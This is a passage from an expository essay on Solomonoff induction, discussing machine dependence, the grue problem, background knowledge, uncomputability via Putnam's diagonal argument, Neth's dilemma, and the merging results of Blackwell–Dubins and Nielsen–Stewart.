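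In a simplified walk between only U_nice and U_bad, U_bad would lead straight back to U_nice, while U_nice would lead to U_bad about once in 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ moves, so U_bad's share of the walk would be negligible. Müller would average the machines' priors, weighted by these shares. The million-bit string has a probability of more than one half on U_bad, but its average probability would be within a factor of two of its tiny probability on U_nice.

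However, Müller proves that no stable shares exist when the walk includes all machines. He constructs an endless series of universal machines in which the probability of moving from each machine to the next rapidly approaches one. If that probability were, for example, 3/4 at the first machine, 7/8 at the second, 15/16 at the third and so on, the probability of continuing along the series forever would be the product of these fractions, about 58 per cent. The walk can therefore follow the series forever and never return. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

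The walk has stable shares on some smaller collections of machines, but someone has to pick the collection, and Müller shows that none is uniquely natural. If you relabel the outputs of all the machines in any collection that works, using the same computable, reversible rule, every prefix that made one machine imitate another still does, so the relabelled collection works just as well.

Müller describes this as renaming the objects that the strings stand for. Applying the same renaming to a stream of observations reproduces the grue puzzle. Let 0 stand for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, and let the renaming swap 0s and 1s from date T onwards. If "zeros forever" has a short program on some machine, "zeros until T, then ones" has the same program on the renamed machine. The original and renamed collections have exactly the same pattern of imitation, so no ranking based on that pattern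 can favour green over grue.

Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too. His argument is convincing for any method that considers only how machines relate to one another. Someone who also considers what the strings mean, for example that a 0 is a sensation of green, has more information for choosing a machine, but they need a reason to think that the world is simple in those terms. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a natural encoding may be easier to defend than a natural machine, but their suggestion faces the same problem, because relabelling is a change of encoding.

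### Agreeing on a machine, or averaging over several

People could also settle on a machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal machine as a *Schelling point*, an option people can coordinate on because it stands out. Each person's knowledge would go into a separate store, or oracle, which programs can consult. The store would include interpreters for the person's preferred languages. If people already share three machines, it could hold an interpreter for each, and a program would need only about two bits to specify which one it uses. The choice of minimal machine would then matter little, and the store's influence would appear explicitly in the error bounds.

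The proposal makes people's assumptions easier to see but doesn't reduce them. The minimal machine and the store together behave as a single universal machine, as stated in the proposal, and anyone could put an interpreter for G in the store. Agreement on a machine isn't evidence for it either, because if everyone settled on a gruesome machine, they would share its false prediction about emeralds after T.

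Another way to avoid choosing a machine is to average the priors of several. A learner that gives half its weight to one machine's prior and half to another's will lose at most one bit more than a learner that used the better of the two throughout. Averaging equally over a thousand machines adds at most ten bits. These are small additions to total log loss, but on an untested question averaging only produces a compromise. An ordinary machine and G predict the first t bits identically, so an equal average of the two still gives a probability of about one half to the continuation built into G.

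Averaging over all universal machines requires weighting each one, and the weights can't be equal. Young shows that such averages produce the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, so the choice of weights is as free as the choice of a single machine. Young takes this as a partial answer to the problem of natural machines, concluding that any class of machines with desirable properties for induction can't include machines that give arbitrary weights to other machines.

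### Putting existing knowledge first

The remedies so far try to choose a good machine without using knowledge of the world. Rathmanner and Hutter also describe two ways to use background knowledge. The learner can treat it as an extra input that programs may consult, so that a hypothesis counts as simple if its description is short given that knowledge. Or the learner can put the knowledge before the new data, as if it had observed it first. They recommend the first method for partial theories and the second for past observations, and consider the two nearly equivalent.

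Rathmanner and Hutter expect that the first method should never slow learning, because extra input can't lengthen the shortest program for the truth by more than a constant. This holds for the error bound, but background knowledge can also shorten the programs for false hypotheses. Suppose the true hypothesis takes 300 bits with or without the knowledge, while a false one drops from 310 bits to 290. The odds then change from about a thousand to one in favour of the truth to about a thousand to one against it.

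The second method is Hutter's remedy for short sequences, and one can work out exactly how much it helps. Let c be the compiler constant from the learner's machine, U, to a better machine, V. Conditioning on a record divides each machine's probabilities by the probability it gave to that record. The dominance inequality between U and V therefore still holds afterwards, with a new constant:

constant after the record = c − (log loss of U on the record − log loss of V on the record).

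The record reduces the constant c only by the number of bits by which V has outpredicted U on that record. If c is 5,200 bits and V predicted the record 5,000 bits better, 200 bits remain. If both machines predicted the record equally well, all 5,200 bits remain, whether the record contains a thousand observations or all of science. If U predicted the record better, the constant increases.

For G, the record has no effect at all before time t, so the ten-bit constant stays at ten bits.

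A longer record does test more machines. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so pooling all their observations would multiply a lifetime's data by about that factor. But specifying a header that outlasts the pooled record takes only about 37 more bits than specifying one that outlasts a single life. Pooling also adds nothing to what the theory already assumes about each learner's own experience, because, as Rathmanner and Hutter note, an agent that has applied Solomonoff's method since birth has all its earlier observations in its record.

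An evolved brain is another kind of record of past evidence. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 6 × 10⁹ bits at two bits a letter, which is about as much as a person takes in during thirty years of waking life at ten bits a second. Only part of the genome affects the brain, though. Natural selection tested our ancestors' expectations about falling, food and other people, so a newborn's expectations are probably much better than those of an arbitrary machine. But two ancestors who differed only in what they expected after date T would have been equally successful until T. Selection could still have favoured the one without a built-in date, since extra brain tissue uses energy. That would help explain why people find "green" more natural than "grue", but it wouldn't be evidence about the colour of emeralds after T.

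### The machine as prior information

An evolved brain can be treated either as part of the evidence or as the learner's machine. Solomonoff takes the second approach when he lets researchers build short definitions of useful concepts into the machine.

Giving a concept a short name can help much more than it can hurt. Suppose a concept takes 200 bits to define on a plain machine, and a researcher gives it a ten-bit name. If the true hypothesis uses the concept, its program becomes 190 bits shorter, and the upper bound on expected squared error falls by about 66. The name takes up one of the 1,024 possible ten-bit codes, so rival hypotheses lose only about 0.0014 bits of weight for each instruction in their programs.

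Carlsmith objects that adjusting the machine to suit one's beliefs looks like cheating, because it can make Solomonoff induction predict anything. His example is "my desk is about to turn into an elephant". This becomes the most probable prediction if the machine's shortest programs print exactly what he would observe if it happened.

Solomonoff's defenders can answer that he allows only definitions that researchers have reason to think useful, and nobody has reason to expect the elephant. The rule is sensible, but the theory provides no way to enforce it. The elephant machine is as universal as any other, and its user will assign the elephant a high probability until they see that the desk hasn't changed. The defence depends on what counts as a good reason, which is part of what a theory of induction was supposed to explain.

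If a researcher chooses a machine because of past evidence, it matters how they use that evidence. One person told Carlsmith that if our universe looks likely on a machine resembling the programming language Python, we should start with such a machine. Carlsmith finds this strange, because a fundamental prior describes what to expect before any evidence, and evidence should change the posterior instead. He adds that the distinction may not be sharp, since a learner on another machine will also give more weight to programs that begin with a Python interpreter.

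Conditioning on the record and adopting a new machine can give very different results. Suppose the compiler constant to the Python-like machine is 5,200 bits, and that machine has predicted the record 1,000 bits better than the learner's own. Conditioning on the record reduces the constant to 4,200 bits, while adopting the Python-like machine reduces it to zero, although the evidence doesn't support removing those last 4,200 bits.

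Researchers who rebuild their machines also risk counting evidence twice. Hawthorne's 100 tosses of a bent coin gave about 14 bits of evidence for one hypothesis over another. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the odds after the tosses should be about 18,000 to one. A researcher who builds those 14 bits into the machine and then conditions on the same tosses will get odds of more than 300 million to one. To avoid this, the researcher must exclude from the data any evidence already built into the machine.

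Vallinder suggests a more principled way to choose the definitions, drawing on the philosopher Jon Williamson's argument that an agent's language gives her information about her world. Vallinder would first assign strings to sensory observations, then pick a machine on which the terms of the agent's language have short programs. English has a word for green but not for grue, so an English speaker's machine would favour "all emeralds are green".

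This proposal has some force, because people tend to keep words that help them describe and predict things. However, a word's success so far is itself past evidence, and "grue" would have described every emerald observed before T just as accurately. Vallinder doesn't expect to convince everyone. He offers the unconvinced the invariance theorem as partial reassurance, but says we would still need a way to discriminate between machines.

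### Accepting that no machine is privileged

The last option is to stop looking for a justification. Sterkenburg describes a "Bayesian establishment view", which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires people to have coherent degrees of belief and to update them by conditioning, but it doesn't determine which degrees of belief they start with. A prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and no argument can justify it absolutely. The choice of a universal machine is another such assumption.

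Carlsmith's remark that other Bayesians are in the same position supports this view. Some of them believe in one true prior that everybody ought to have, but he sees no way to identify it even if it exists. His point is a fair defence against critics who have arbitrary priors of their own, but accepting it means giving up the claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of the priors.

Some preference for short programs would remain under any prior. Carlsmith gives a simple argument for this, which he credits to Ben Weinstein-Raun. At most a thousand programs can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more, because otherwise the total would exceed one. A similar limit applies to any other threshold, so beyond some length every program must fall below it. But a prior could favour longer programs over shorter ones up to a length of 10¹⁷ bits and only then begin to decline. The argument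 therefore gives no reason to prefer a 300-bit hypothesis to a 400-bit one.

Other people whom Carlsmith spoke to reinterpret the choice as an ethical one. On their view, giving a possible world a short program means caring about it more. This removes the demand for a justification, because people can care about different things without being mistaken. But the numbers assigned to possible worlds then no longer measure how likely those worlds are. Carlsmith is sceptical of the idea as a quick fix, and thinks its supporters would have to work out what it means for the rest of epistemology.

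Vallinder asks why anyone who accepts language dependence outright would still bother with universal machines and uncomputable functions, but he sees two main advantages in Solomonoff's prior. It gives every hypothesis in an infinite list a positive probability in a way he considers non-arbitrary, and it minimises the number of errors and changes of mind in the worst case. The first advantage is weaker than it sounds because, although the probabilities are positive on every machine, their sizes depend on the machine, and those sizes determine what the learner believes during its life.

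Sterkenburg thinks that little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" The math does let two people calculate a limit on how much either could lose by not having started with the other's machine. But any Bayesian has such a limit. As Sterkenburg's own proof shows, a Bayesian who gives a rival method of prediction a weight of w will never fall more than −log₂ w bits behind it. A universal machine gives such a limit for every computable rival, including ones nobody has thought of, but for most of them the limit is far more bits than a person will ever receive.

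## Does the guarantee hold for a learner whose beliefs can be computed?

The guarantees so far apply to a learner who holds the exact Solomonoff prior. No computer can calculate that prior, and presumably no brain can either. A real person needs a prior that can be computed, and no such prior is guaranteed to predict about as well as every computable rival in the long run.

### Why no program can compute the prior

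A computer can estimate the prior of a string x by running every program for longer and longer, and adding 2^(−length) each time one of them finishes printing x. The sum can only rise, and it approaches the true value. But some programs run for a long time before they print anything, and others never print anything. Turing proved that no general method can tell the two kinds apart, so the computer can't determine how much weight is still missing from the sum.

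Predictions are even harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such sums. Suppose the computer has so far found programs with a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰ that print 0 after x, and programs with a total weight of 2⁻¹² that print 1. The probability of a 1 is then 20 per cent. If an eight-bit program then prints x followed by 1, the probability jumps to 81 per cent, and programs found later could lower it again. Sterkenburg notes that running the computation for longer doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

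The mixture of all computable hypotheses, which leaves out every program that gets stuck, is also uncomputable, because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that never get stuck.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

A cleverer method of calculation wouldn't help, as an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. Putnam published it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Take any computable rule for predicting the next bit, and build a sequence like this:

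1. Compute the rule's probabilities for the next bit, given the sequence so far.
2. Add whichever bit has a probability of one half or less.
3. Repeat forever.

The sequence is computable because the rule is. Yet at every step the rule gives the next bit a probability of at most 1/2, a log loss of at least one bit. It therefore gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), and the infinite sequence a probability of zero.

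The sequence can be very simple. One of Hutter's two raven learners starts by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally likely. After it has seen k black ravens among n, the probability it gives to the next one being black is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If ties go to white, Putnam's procedure produces a sequence that alternates between white and black forever, starting with white. The pattern is easy to spot, but the learner keeps giving roughly even odds.

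The argument also proves that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. If it were computable, there would be a computable sequence on which Solomonoff's learner lost at least one bit per observation. But that learner's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, at most K bits. Sterkenburg concludes more generally that no predictor can be both computable and reliable on every computable sequence.

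Over a lifetime, the two kinds of learner could differ greatly in how much they lose. The program for Putnam's sequence is the program for the rule plus a few instructions. If the program for the rule is 10,000 bits long, Solomonoff's learner would lose only a little more than 10,000 bits. Someone who followed the rule and observed ten bits a second would lose at least 6 × 10⁹ bits in the waking hours of thirty years.

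### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

Defenders who say that different machines eventually lead to the same beliefs rely on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem about shared evidence. Suppose that a prior P gives zero probability to every event that has zero probability under another prior, Q, whether or not the reverse is true. (Mathematicians say that P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q.) Then P assigns probability one to the two *merging*, meaning that their largest disagreement about any event shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates.

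Two Solomonoff priors meet the condition in both directions because each dominates the other. (This treats "the output stops here" as one more possible observation.)

A guarantee that holds with probability one can still have exceptions. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) discusses the exceptions to Solomonoff's own convergence theorem, which compares the learner with the true source. The learner can fail to converge even on some sequences that are *Martin-Löf random* for the source, meaning roughly that they pass every statistical test a computer could carry out. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which sequences the learner does converge on. Saarinen (2025) cites this kind of failure as evidence that Solomonoff's predictor fails in more circumstances than people first thought.

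The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and shared evidence can increase disagreement before reducing it. Nielsen and Stewart give an example with a single coin toss in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 10 per cent likely, another thinks it is 90 per cent likely, and both regard the coin as fair and unrelated to the claim. A bet pays if the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or if it lands tails and the claim is false. Before the toss, both give the bet a 50 per cent chance of paying. After seeing heads, the first person gives it 10 per cent and the second gives it 90 per cent. Two Solomonoff learners could also disagree more after seeing the same evidence.

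*Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) addresses a related question, how quickly a computable Bayesian's estimates approach the truth. It shows that for one class of quantities, some random streams of data have a computable rate of convergence, so a program could take the accuracy you want and return a sufficient number of observations. For a wider class of quantities, it describes settings where every suitably random stream has at least one quantity with no computable rate. Even where a computable rate exists, the number of observations needed could be far larger than a lifetime provides.

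### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff's theory answer two objections in ways that don't fit together. When critics say that the prior depends on an arbitrary machine, defenders reply that different Solomonoff priors converge. When critics say that nobody can compute the prior, defenders reply that computers can approximate it. The trouble is that the approximations need not converge:

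1. A real learner has to use a computable prior.
2. By Putnam's argument, that prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence.
3. Two approximations may rule out different sequences.
4. If they do, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply, and the two learners may never agree, however much evidence they share.

A defender of Solomonoff induction can therefore keep the exact prior, whose predictions converge but can't be computed, or switch to a computable approximation and lose the argument that evidence eventually outweighs the arbitrary choice of machine.

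Neth considers the reply that the approximation is only a tool for estimating the learner's real beliefs, which follow the exact prior. Sterkenburg gives a good reason to doubt this reply. To make a prediction, the learner has to stop computing at some point, and nobody can follow a stopping rule that isn't computable. But a computable rule makes the whole procedure a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

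Neth's argument seems to have attracted little published reply. Sterkenburg restates it in a footnote to his March 2026 paper without disputing it. He also strengthens it by pointing out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and computing limits. Even Ada's rule qualifies by that standard, so the advice to use an approximation excludes almost nothing.

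### How far apart can two computable learners drift?

Nielsen and Stewart prove what happens when absolute continuity fails, assuming that Q gives positive probability to every finite record that P does. They split P into two parts. A share δ of its probability is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and the remaining 1 − δ lies on an event with probability zero under Q. P then gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to *polarising*, which means that their largest disagreement about any event approaches one. P gives probability zero to anything in between, such as a disagreement that settles at 0.6.

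Hutter's ravens provide an example. Ada gives "all ravens are black" a probability of zero. Hutter's other learner, whom we can call Ben, starts it at one half and otherwise agrees with Ada, so δ is one half. If a white raven ever turns up, Ben drops the law and the two agree exactly. If every raven is black, their beliefs develop like this:

| Black ravens seen | Next is black (Ada) | Next is black (Ben) | All later ones are black (Ada) | All later ones are black (Ben) |
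|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 99.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 0% | 99.9% |

Ada's prior odds against the law are infinite, so no number of observed ravens can overcome them. She and Ben end up disagreeing almost completely about the law but making nearly the same prediction about the next raven.

Ada's infinite disadvantage also does her little harm in a limited life, and a finite disadvantage can do much more. Her total log loss after n black ravens is log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 33 bits after 6 × 10⁹ ravens, while Ben loses less than one bit. The machine with a header of 10¹⁷ bits has only a finite disadvantage, but its user loses a bit on every observation for life.

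Whether the guarantee holds depends on what the learner has ruled out. If the ravens alternate between white and black, Ada loses at least 6 × 10⁹ bits over the same number of birds, while a learner who had given the alternating pattern a probability of one half would lose one bit.

Absolute continuity can also fail by a tiny margin. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of an event that has probability zero under Q and one in a million under P. If that is the only such event, P still assigns a probability of 99.9999 per cent to merging with Q. They deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, because it assumes a lot of initial agreement and nobody has a principled way to choose the prior with which everyone else's should be absolutely continuous. Huttegger and colleagues are more sympathetic to such conditions, which they see as requiring people to share some basic assumptions about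 how the data arise.

### What a restricted class keeps

Sterkenburg's limit of −log₂ w bits, where w is the weight that a mixture initially gives a predictor, holds for any countable class of predictors, whether or not the class is universal. A computable mixture of a million equally weighted predictors therefore stays within 20 bits of the best of them. The earlier calculations based on this limit still hold for members of the class, and the limit is more useful to a person with a finite lifetime than a guarantee of eventual agreement that doesn't specify when.

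The class can be infinite and still computable. For example, a learner could keep every program but require it to print its nth bit within n² steps, and replace its predictions with even odds from the moment it misses a deadline. Long programs have little weight in total, so a computer can calculate this mixture as accurately as anyone likes. The learner is then safe against every program that always meets its deadlines. (Computable doesn't mean practical, since there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits to try as programs.)

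Putnam's argument still produces a computable sequence that defeats this learner, but no program can print that sequence within the time limit. If one could, the mixture would include that program and lose only a finite number of bits.

With a time limit, the speed of an interpreter matters. An interpreter that lets U imitate V adds a fixed number of bits to each program and also slows it down. If it runs V's programs ten times more slowly, a program that just meets its deadlines on V will miss them on U. A learner on U may then give no weight to a sequence that has substantial weight for a learner on V, even though the compiler constant is small. The learner on U can prevent this by allowing ten times as many steps, plus the time the interpreter needs to start up and keep track of V's deadlines. The compiler constant then limits the loss as before.

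Two people who know each other's priors can also fix the problem. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, each mixes 99 per cent of their own prior with 1 per cent of the other's. Neither new prior can then give any event more than 99 times the probability that the other gives it, so neither person can fall more than 6.6 bits behind the other. Each also falls at most 0.015 bits behind their own old prior. But this works only for rivals they know about, because by Putnam's argument no computable prior can give some weight to every computable rival.

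Huttegger and colleagues give a more general condition under which computable priors come to agree about the next observation. Let ν and μ be computable priors that give every finite string a positive probability. Suppose that the total excess log loss of someone who uses μ, as expected under ν, stays below some finite limit. Then on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for ν, the gap between the two priors' next predictions shrinks to zero fast enough that a standard measure of the gap has a finite sum. A mixture that gives ν weight w meets the condition, since its total excess loss never exceeds −log₂ w bits. Ada doesn't meet it with respect to Ben, because Ben expects her excess loss to grow without limit. Huttegger and colleagues don't claim that any computable prior is universal.

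How much a person loses by using a computable prior therefore depends on which hypotheses it leaves out. The time-limited learner leaves out only sequences that are slow to compute. To produce Putnam's sequence for that learner, the source of the data would have to run the learner's whole calculation at every step and then output the opposite of what the learner predicts. An opponent with the learner's program and a faster computer might do that, but there is no obvious way for the colors of ravens and emeralds to depend on the learner's calculation. But Ada's prior leaves out "all ravens are black" and a simple alternating pattern, both of which a very short program could print. Two people with computable priors can differ in which hypotheses they include as well as in how much weight they give them, and the compiler constant measures only the difference in weight.
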